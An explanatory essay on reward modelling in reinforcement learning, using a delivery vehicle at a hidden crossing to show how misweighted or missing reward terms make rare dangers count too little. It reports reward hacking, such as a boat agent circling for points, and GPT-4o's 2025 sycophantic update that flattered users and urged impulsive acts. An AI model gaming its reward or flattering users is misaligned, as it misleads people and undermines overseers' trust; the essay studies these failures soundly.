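# Whether a learned reward function can be trusted: wrong priorities, rare safety cases and the limits of explanation

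## What a learned reward function is and how its priorities can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A rule called the reward function scores each action, and training adjusts the system to make its total score as high as possible. For a board game, designers can take the reward function from the rules, giving one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody can write such a formula for driving considerately or answering a question well, so developers often use a reward function learned from people's judgements instead. The trained system then acts on whatever priorities the learned function contains. If the function penalises some danger too lightly, successful training will produce a system that takes that risk too often.

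### Reward, return and policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *actions* are turning the heater on or off. The *reward* at each step is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely, and the policy settles into a sensible rule.

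Training aims at the total over a whole run, which researchers call the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce many different runs. The policy is trained to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average return over those runs, weighted by how probable each one is. A small gain on almost every run can therefore outweigh a terrible loss on a very few, depending only on the sizes of the gain and the loss and on their probabilities.

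Expected return ranks every possible policy from best to worst. A different reward function usually gives a different ranking, and so a different best policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimisation algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. The thermostat is a mild example, because its reward leaves out fuel use. Two policies that hold the room at 70°F earn the same return even if one burns twice as much fuel.

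### Learning the reward from comparisons

Driving is much harder to score than room temperature. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside, and a reward function has to combine all of these into one number. Few people could say how many seconds of delay are as bad as frightening one cyclist, but most can say which of two short drives they prefer when shown both.

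Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the modern method on that ability. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. One neural network, the *reward model*, learned to give higher total reward to the clips that people preferred. A second network, the policy, trained on the reward model's output instead of the game's score. As the policy trained, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and their judgements updated the reward model. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

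Developers of language models use the same scheme with a few changes. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward model usually gives the finished answer a single score. The reward used to be a fixed part of the environment, and now the developer makes it. Lambert describes this change as a gain in control, but it also means the developer can make the reward badly.

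What connects people's choices to the scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score that the reward model gives to behaviour $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. To fit the model, developers take each recorded choice, compute its probability under the current scores, and adjust the network to increase that probability. In symbols, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

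A reward model predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes no predicted choice, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the reward model as a proxy that developers should test on comparisons kept out of training, on the calibration of its probabilities and on the behaviour that results from using it.

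The curve also flattens out, which matters more for safety. Once $B$ is much worse than $A$, the formula predicts a near-certain preference for $A$, and making $B$ a hundred times worse barely changes the prediction. A person's preference for an uneventful drive over a crash therefore shows that the crash is worse, but very little about how much worse. Christiano and colleagues deliberately flattened the curve further. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

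*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points to a mismatch between how developers fit a reward model and how they use it. They fit it to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, which can fall short of the best one as a result. The sizes of the rewards matter when training a policy. For example, whether a likely gain is worth the risk of an unlikely loss depends on how large the loss is, and a reward model may predict comparisons correctly without getting that size right.

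### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

A learned reward function is wrong when it disagrees with the *intended reward*, the function that would rank behaviours as the people responsible want them ranked. Usually nobody has written the intended reward down.

In simulation, researchers can write down both the true reward and a faulty one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, constructed nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They use the term *misweighting* for a reward that includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, a traffic controller might be meant to shorten commutes and also to limit acceleration, which uses fuel and causes emissions.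 A reward that gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted, even though it includes both goals.

A reward has a *missing term* when it leaves out a consideration entirely. One of the epidemic rewards covered public health and the economy but not political cost. The larger of two policies trained on it imposed restrictions early, before the public could see much sign of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but risked public unrest, which the reward did not measure. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that includes progress but not the passengers' experience. The car may accelerate and brake violently, because under that reward even the smallest gain in progress outweighs any amount of discomfort.

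A *stand-in* is a measurable quantity used in place of the real aim. Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Smaller policies let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger policies stopped those cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the cars on the ramp were not moving.

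Pan and colleagues class both missing terms and stand-ins as "ontological" errors. They use a separate category, "scope", for a reward that measures the right thing in only some places, such as speed on highways but not on side streets. A scope error works like a missing term, since nothing that happens outside the measured area affects the reward. Missing terms and stand-ins are still worth separating because they need different repairs. A reviewer can check whether a stand-in still tracks the aim, but the reward function contains no sign of a term that was left out.

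Faulty rewards do not always do harm. In Pan and colleagues' table, five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the true reward, but only one of the four misweightings did. This is a reason not to be alarmed by every imperfect weight. But the Atari misweighting, which the table lists as harmless, lowered the true reward in a separate run once training went on long enough. All four misweightings also concerned things that happen constantly, such as lane changes or illness during an epidemic, so the count is weak evidence about a wrong weight on a rare accident.

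### Faulty policies and loopholes

Bad behaviour can also come from a policy that fails to optimise a good reward. The simplest cause is too little training, as with the thermostat in its first hours. A subtler cause is *goal misgeneralisation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because its policy had learned to go to that place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. The same work adds that a wrong reward and a policy that generalises badly from it can occur together.

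In principle, we can tell whether the reward function or the policy is at fault by computing the returns of the bad behaviour and the wanted behaviour under the reward function used in training. In the coin experiment, the wanted behaviour scores higher, so the reward function ranked the two correctly and the policy failed to learn the right one. On the highway ramp, the bad behaviour scores higher, so more training will not help, and in the traffic experiment more capable policies did worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between poor execution and a system that carries out its task effectively but with consequences its designers wanted to avoid.

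Most well-known stories about faulty rewards involve loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that an agent with a high score would have finished the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Knox and colleagues object that the name unfairly blames the agent, which correctly optimised a flawed measure.

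Like the boat in the lagoon, a vehicle with misweighted priorities correctly optimises a flawed measure, but it does so by doing what the reward ranks first, without exploiting a loophole. An observer sees competent driving, with the parcels on time and the vehicle stopping for people in plain view, and at certain moments a trade-off that the people responsible would have made the other way. Designers who see a burning boat going in circles can tell that something is wrong with the score, but passing a row of parked cars slightly too fast looks like ordinary driving. The distinction between reward hacking and misweighting is not perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues use "reward hacking" for misweighting as well, and one could describe their cars stuck on the ramp as either.

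### The hidden crossing

Suppose a delivery vehicle's route has many crossings where a parked van hides the pavement, and at each one the vehicle can slow down or keep its speed. Slowing down reduces the reward by 1 unit because of the lost time. Keeping its speed carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone, which we assume slowing down removes entirely. The intended reward function penalizes a collision by 1,000,000 units, but the learned one penalizes it by only 10,000.

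Researchers use a similar scene as a test. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) places a zebra crossing behind a stationary van in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one version the pedestrian is briefly visible before disappearing behind the van, and in the other the pedestrian stays hidden until stepping into the road. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) varies the obstacle from a small vehicle that hides part of the pedestrian to a large van that hides the pedestrian completely.

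The hazard also occurs outside simulators. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said the vehicle had performed exactly as planned. The collision is not evidence of a wrong reward function, but a system can perform as planned even if its design weighed the risk incorrectly.

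With the numbers above, the delivery vehicle's reward is misweighted. It counts both time and collisions, but the collision penalty is a hundredth of what it should be. Small changes would give the reward one of the other errors instead. If it counted only collisions with people whom the sensors had already detected, it would lack a term for the hidden pedestrian. If it penalised hard braking as a convenient sign of danger, it would contain a stand-in, and driving steadily past the van would score as perfectly safe whenever nobody stepped out.

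If the vehicle keeps its speed at such a crossing, a developer may want to know why. A *reward decomposition* shows how much each part of the reward, such as saved time or the risk of a collision, contributed to the choice. A *feature attribution* identifies the parts of the input, perhaps a patch of the camera image, that most influenced the choice. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered the choice, for instance a pedestrian in view. Any of these may accurately explain the vehicle's choice without testing whether the figure of 10,000 is right, so the developer still has to ask what would justify trusting the reward itself.

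## How a wrong weight or a missing term produces the same mistake every time

The delivery vehicle's choice at a hidden crossing comes down to one comparison. Slowing down costs 1 unit for certain. Keeping its speed costs the collision penalty $C$ multiplied by the chance $p$ of hitting someone. A policy that maximises expected return therefore slows down only if

$$p \times C > 1.$$

When $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the intended penalty of 1,000,000 gives an expected loss of 10, so the vehicle slows. The learned penalty of 10,000 gives an expected loss of 0.1, so the vehicle keeps its speed.

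This comparison is the same on every pass, so the vehicle never slows at a crossing of this kind. But a collision happens only about once in 100,000 passes, and there is a 37% chance that 100,000 passes go by without one. A vehicle making 100 such passes a day would hit someone about every three years, while a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would hit someone about once a day.

The vehicle's choice changes at a penalty of 100,000. A learned penalty of 200,000 would be only a fifth of the intended one, yet the vehicle would still slow at every one of these crossings. At 99,000 it would slow at none of them, the same as with no penalty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward need not lead to worse behaviour, and that the effect depends on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives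 the condition for trouble, which is that the faulty reward scores some bad output above the best one.

The *indifference point* is the probability of harm at which slowing and keeping speed score equally. It equals the reward lost by slowing divided by the penalty for harm, which is 1 in 1,000,000 for the intended reward and 1 in 10,000 for the learned one. Slowing scores higher under both rewards when a pedestrian is in plain view and the risk is 1 in 100, and keeping speed scores higher under both when the road is open and the risk is 1 in 10 million. The two rewards rank the actions differently only when the risk falls between the two indifference points, as it does at the hidden crossing, so the vehicle can look careful almost everywhere else.

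*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows a switch of this kind in a teaching simulation on a grid of 25 squares. The agent earns 10 points at a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 per step, and points count for slightly less the later they come. A pit four steps away ends the attempt. Jueng varied the reward for falling into the pit and calculated that the pit becomes the best destination once that reward exceeds 7.774 points. When the reward was 20 points, the trained agent went to the pit in all ten training runs.

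With the pit at 5 points, the agent also went to the pit in all ten, although the best policy under that reward still walks to the goal. The agent had fallen into the nearer pit so often that it never learned what the goal was worth. Because the two agents behaved alike, Jueng could tell the wrong reward from the failed training only by computing the best policy.

### Why better training makes the mistake firmer

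An untrained vehicle slows at about half of the crossings. The learned reward favours keeping speed by 0.9 units on every pass, so training makes the vehicle keep its speed more often. One standard model of a partly trained policy makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{v/\tau}$, where $v$ is the action's expected return and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation. In this model, the vehicle slows at 48% of crossings when $\tau = 10$, at 29% when $\tau = 1$, and at about 1 in 8,000 when $\tau = 0.1$. Each pass at speed loses 9 units of intended reward compared with slowing, so the *regret* grows as optimisation gets stronger.

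Crashes during training do not correct this mistake. The penalty for a crash is 10,000 units, but the vehicle makes an average of 100,000 passes per crash, and those passes save it about 100,000 units of time. Averaged over enough experience, the learned reward is therefore still higher for driving fast.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain such switches geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of frequencies form a many-sided solid, and expected return increases steadily in one direction across it, so some corner is always a best policy. A small error in the reward tilts that direction slightly and usually leaves the same corner best. Past a critical angle, another corner becomes best, and the trained policy changes abruptly to match it.

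Researchers tested how often optimisation backfires by building small artificial worlds and blending pairs of random rewards to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, performance on the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation strengthened. Because the worlds and rewards were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in real systems, but it does show that the effect can occur without an elaborate loophole.

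Even that decline may not appear in the score for a whole delivery route. As the vehicle learns to steer, stop and find the address, its total score on the intended reward can keep rising throughout training while it settles on the wrong action at hidden crossings. A developer who watched only the total could miss the mistake.

In language models the same amplification acts on whole answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$ that people's choices happened to reward:

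$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

Training that also penalises departures from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. Suppose two equally good answers have the spurious feature at 1 and 0 respectively, and the reward is 90% right ($\alpha = 0.9$). With $\tau = 1$, training raises the odds of the first answer against the second by about 10%. Weakening the penalty to $\tau = 0.01$ multiplies those odds by about 22,000, although the flaw in the reward is the same size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

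One could stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that prevented every decline in their experiments, provided the developer knows an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. The rule also lost 10% to 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. At the crossing, a vehicle whose training stopped early would sometimes slow because it had not finished learning, regardless of the danger.

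### What happens to a term the reward leaves out

A misweighted reward favours caution once the danger is large enough, but a reward that gives no weight to a collision never does, because $p \times C$ is zero whatever the danger. With a reward that ignores undetected pedestrians, the vehicle would pass the parked van at full speed even if the chance of a hidden pedestrian were 1 in 10 and the time saved were worth only a thousandth of a unit.

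*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot optimises such a reward indefinitely. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's reward includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. More of any attribute is better, but a resource limit forces trade-offs. The first theorem is that if the optimisation reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in the reward, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

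Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can go below zero, the best total is 20, with each value at 5. A ranking system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

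Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing the omitted attributes is not always a disaster. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's total falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns. For example, the first gains in revenue may be worth some lost diversity, but later gains are not.

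This theory applies to a given system only to the extent that the omitted attribute competes with the ones the reward includes. Speed and safety compete at a hidden crossing, but on an open road smooth driving may serve both. The theorems also describe an endpoint without estimating how soon a system approaches it. They cover only attributes that the reward omits entirely, so they do not apply to a collision penalty that is merely too small.

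Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The robot can hold all omitted attributes at their starting values, or people can keep updating the reward so it always contains the attributes they currently care about most. Under further assumptions, each repair guarantees an improvement, and the two together lead to the best possible state. Holding omitted attributes fixed requires a way to protect things nobody has listed. Updating the reward works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and at the crossing they would have to notice a collision that happens once in 100,000 passes.

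Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the worry to very capable systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed reward that scores only outcomes must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want in order to avoid catastrophe. The developer has to identify enough safe outcomes that some can still be reached when many turn out to be unreachable. In their model, limiting how hard the system optimises can make even a poor reward useful.

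The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because reward learning depends on generalising from some outcomes to others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The model also assumes that random behaviour is harmless. That is reasonable for a coding agent, which would struggle to get a bad change accepted, but not for a car.

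### What simulations found

Pan and colleagues provided much of the early experimental evidence. They used their nine faulty rewards mainly to test whether more capable policies do worse. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tasks also the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. More capable policies often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size, where the policy switched to a different strategy, such as stopping cars on the ramp. Results from the smaller networks showed little sign of the switch, so extrapolating from them would have missed it.

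The main results list only one misweighting as harmful, a reward that penalized lane changes too little, but this count may understate the problem. For a separate test of methods that detect bad policies, one of the authors labelled policies by comparing their true reward with that of other policies. The "problematic" label went to 7 of 10 policies trained on one misweighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 trained on the other, although the main results list one of these two rewards as harmless. The detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

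In most cases the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, even where optimising the faulty one did harm. The crossing is a more extreme example. The learned and intended rewards differ only in the penalty for a collision, so even over a million passes in which nobody is hit, their scores would be identical at every step and perfectly correlated.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that a faulty reward usually correlates with the true one in the situations an existing "base" policy reaches, but that the correlation breaks down when training leads the new policy elsewhere. Its remedy is to penalise the new policy for reaching situations, or taking actions in them, much more often than the base policy did. In the traffic task, a base policy modelled on human drivers scored about −2,300 on the true reward. A policy trained on average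 speed scored −57,400 without the penalty and −1,150 with it, while one trained on the true reward scored −930. The −1,150 score was achieved with the best penalty strength, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate.

For the delivery vehicle, the penalty would help to preserve whatever the drivers behind the base policy do at hidden crossings, whether they slow down or make the mistake of driving straight past. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation, which improved worst-case results in their experiments. But a correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour does not limit the reward in situations the base policy never visits, and their guarantee covers only policies that avoid those situations.

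Another approach is to repair the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the developer's reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons between runs of the trained policy and a reference policy. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original scored too highly. On Pan and colleagues' tasks, this worked at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. This is encouraging for the crossing, where one number needs to change. However, a simulated judge with access to the true return made the comparisons. A person comparing two drives past the van would nearly always see two uneventful trips, one slightly slower than the other.

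### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in the balance of a reward has also affected a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for mental health and emotional over-reliance.

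OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

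A developer can upset a balance like this without changing the original signal. Suppose the primary signal rates a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. Training favours the candid answer when user ratings have no weight, but favours the flattering one on every such question once their weight exceeds a third of the primary signal's weight. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones.

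The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, and the small share of users who were given it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

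The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

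The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that the new reward signal used. A model trained to please users should do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the reward didn't give too much weight to pleasing them.

The case is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no experiment that removed only the new signal. Sycophancy was also relatively easy to notice, because it affected ordinary conversations and enough people were using the model to expose it within days. A wrong trade-off that does visible harm once in 100,000 uses could last much longer.

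### Taking safety out of the weighted sum

In all these failures, the reward is a sum, so enough of one good can offset a loss of another. An obvious fix is to prevent saved time from offsetting collisions, and there are three main ways to do this.

*Constrained optimisation* keeps safety as a separate cost and sets a limit on it. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, now counting only time, and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected number of collisions per pass. The task is to

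$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cap. A common method of solving this uses the *Lagrangian*, which turns the cap back into a penalty with an adjustable size $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy's collision rate is above the cap and lowers $\lambda$ while the rate is below it. Suppose the developer allows one collision per million passes. A vehicle that never slows has ten per million, so $\lambda$ rises until it reaches 100,000, the threshold from the start of the example. The cap now determines the penalty, so the mistaken figure of 10,000 no longer has any effect.

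But the cap applies to an average, and the best policy collides as often as the cap allows. It slows at nine crossings out of ten and keeps its speed at the tenth, which yields exactly one collision per million passes. A cap of one collision per 50,000 passes would not make the vehicle slow at all. The cost is also hard to measure during training because collisions are so rare. A batch of 10,000 passes at full speed has about a 90% chance of containing no collision, so most batches would push $\lambda$ down even though the policy is over the cap.

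A *strict rank order* puts safety first and uses time only to break ties. The vehicle slows at every hidden crossing, and designers have no weight to get wrong. But every trip carries some risk, so a vehicle that followed the order literally would never leave the depot. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some level as equal, but then they must choose the level. If they set it at 1 in 50,000, the vehicle does not slow at the crossing.

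A *tail-risk objective* depends on the worst outcomes instead of the average over all of them. A common one is conditional value at risk, here the average of the worst 1%. At the crossing, collisions make up a thousandth of the worst 1% of passes at full speed, so with the learned penalty of 10,000 the average loss in that group is 10. Slowing always gives a loss of 1, so the vehicle slows. Averaging over only the worst 1% multiplies the weight of this rare loss by 100, which happens to cancel the error in the penalty.

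That result depends on treating each pass as a separate run. Suppose the objective is instead based on the worst 1% of whole years, with 100 passes a day. Always slowing loses 36,500 units a year. In the worst 1% of years, a vehicle that never slows has between two and three collisions on average, a loss of about 27,000 units under the learned penalty, so never slowing now scores better than always slowing.

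These methods deal with a wrong weight, and they all need a cost function that registers the danger. With the learned penalty of 10,000 wherever a penalty applies, and each pass as a separate run, the vehicle would behave as follows:

| Method | Risk estimated correctly | Hidden pedestrians left out of the cost | Risk estimated at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
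| Cap of one collision per million passes | Slows at nine crossings in ten | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Strict rank order | Slows | Keeps speed | Slows |
| Average of the worst 1% | Slows | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |

If the cost leaves out hidden pedestrians, a vehicle passing the van at full speed has a measured cost of zero. It satisfies any cap, ties with the slower vehicle on safety, and has no collisions among its worst measured outcomes. If a cost model puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, a hundredth of the true figure, the vehicle again appears to be well below the cap. The strict rank order still works in that case because it counts any risk above zero, which is also why it is impractical without a tolerance. The tail-risk objective would still work with the wrong estimate if the penalty were right, but not if both were wrong.

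Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. They are right about missing terms, since OpenAI could not have capped sycophancy in April 2025 without first measuring it. But the objection goes too far for wrong weights, because a limit on collisions can be easier to set than a weight that trades collisions against delay. A regulator can debate a limit of one collision per million passes, and a company can compare it with its accident records. The limit still requires a cost function, and if developers learn that function from the same data as the reward, it may underrate the same rare dangers.

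## Why learning from data gives rare dangers too little weight

The delivery vehicle's reward gave a collision a hundredth of the intended penalty. This can happen even when the developer is careful. Dangerous situations make up a tiny share of the comparisons a reward model learns from, and a comparison does not record how much worse one outcome is than the other. Training also takes the policy into situations that the comparisons hardly covered. Any one of these problems can give a rare danger too little weight, and each needs a different fix.

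### A tiny share of the comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons between short drives, and 100 of them involve a van that blocks the view of the pavement. A reward model that gets all 100 wrong and everything else right is still 99.9% accurate.

Real reward models are much less accurate than that, which makes the gap even harder to see. People disagree about ordinary behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same pairs of clips from a car-racing game. They disagreed on 23% of the pairs where neither clip showed anything unsafe and both people answered. A reward model tested on answers like these might score about 77%. With 1,000 test comparisons, that figure has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so an error on 0.1% of the data is too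 small to detect. There is also a 37% chance that the test set contains no hidden crossing.

The training loss is just as insensitive. A reward model that scores both drives equally has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on each comparison. Doing this on every hidden crossing raises the average loss over all the data by 0.0007. On ordinary comparisons where people split 77 to 23, even the best reward model has an average loss of at least 0.54. Learning the danger perfectly would therefore reduce the average loss by about an eighth of one per cent, so a developer who stops training when the loss levels off could easily stop before the model has learned the danger.

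Still, 100 examples can be plenty for a large neural network if it can tell hidden crossings from ordinary stretches of road. If it cannot, the thousands of answers favouring the quicker drive outweigh the 100 favouring slowing down.

A developer can address this cause by collecting more comparisons of dangerous situations, giving them more weight in training, and reporting accuracy on them separately. But the developer has to find those situations first, which is also a problem in testing. The extra comparisons also would not settle how large the penalty for danger should be.

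### What a comparison leaves out

The Bradley–Terry curve flattens out at large score gaps, so they all predict almost the same choices. The table shows how many people out of 100,000 the formula expects to choose the worse outcome.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the better outcome | Expected choices of the worse outcome in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 669 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.5 |
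| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 100%, for any practical purpose | 0 |

Suppose 100 people compare a crash with an uneventful drive and all of them prefer the uneventful drive. The chance of that result is 99.5% if the gap in reward between the two is 10, and 100% if the gap is 1,000,000. Nobody could tell from this result which gap is right, and no feasible amount of data would let anyone tell a gap of 10,000 from one of 1,000,000.

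In practice, how often people click the wrong answer determines how large a penalty the reward model learns for a collision. If one answer in 1,000 is a wrong click, a reward gap of $\ln 999$, or about 6.9, between a drive with a collision and one without fits the data best. On the same scale, a delay counts for 1 if people choose the quicker of two uneventful drives 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to these answers would treat a collision as about seven times as bad as the delay. The intended reward makes it a million times as bad, and the vehicle starts to slow only when the ratio reaches 100,000.

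The estimated reward gap depends as much on what the developer assumes about slips as on the slips themselves. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong. Under the plain formula, this implies a gap of 4.6. If the developer instead assumes that 2% of answers are random, half of those would be wrong by chance, which already accounts for the one wrong answer in 100, so the same data fit any large gap.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a related problem, where an algorithm infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of their comparisons. The algorithm must assume a rule connecting what people want to what they do, for instance that they usually pick the best action and make worse mistakes less often. The paper shows that a very mild error in this rule can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

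They also warn against measuring the error by subtracting one reward from the other. Multiplying any reward function by a tiny number makes it almost equal numerically to its own negative, but the two still rank all policies in opposite orders.

#### Why more comparisons cannot settle a trade-off

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm can always find the best language model from comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ only in their answers to two questions, with each model better on one of them. Suppose also that two developers agree about which answer is better in each case but disagree about which question matters more. They would label every comparison identically, so any algorithm given only the labels must recommend the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

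The argument also applies to the delivery vehicle. Suppose one operator counts a collision as 1,000,000 units and another counts it as 10,000. Both prefer a quick drive to a slow one and a slow drive to a crash, so they would give the same answers when comparing these outcomes, even though only the first wants the vehicle to slow at hidden crossings.

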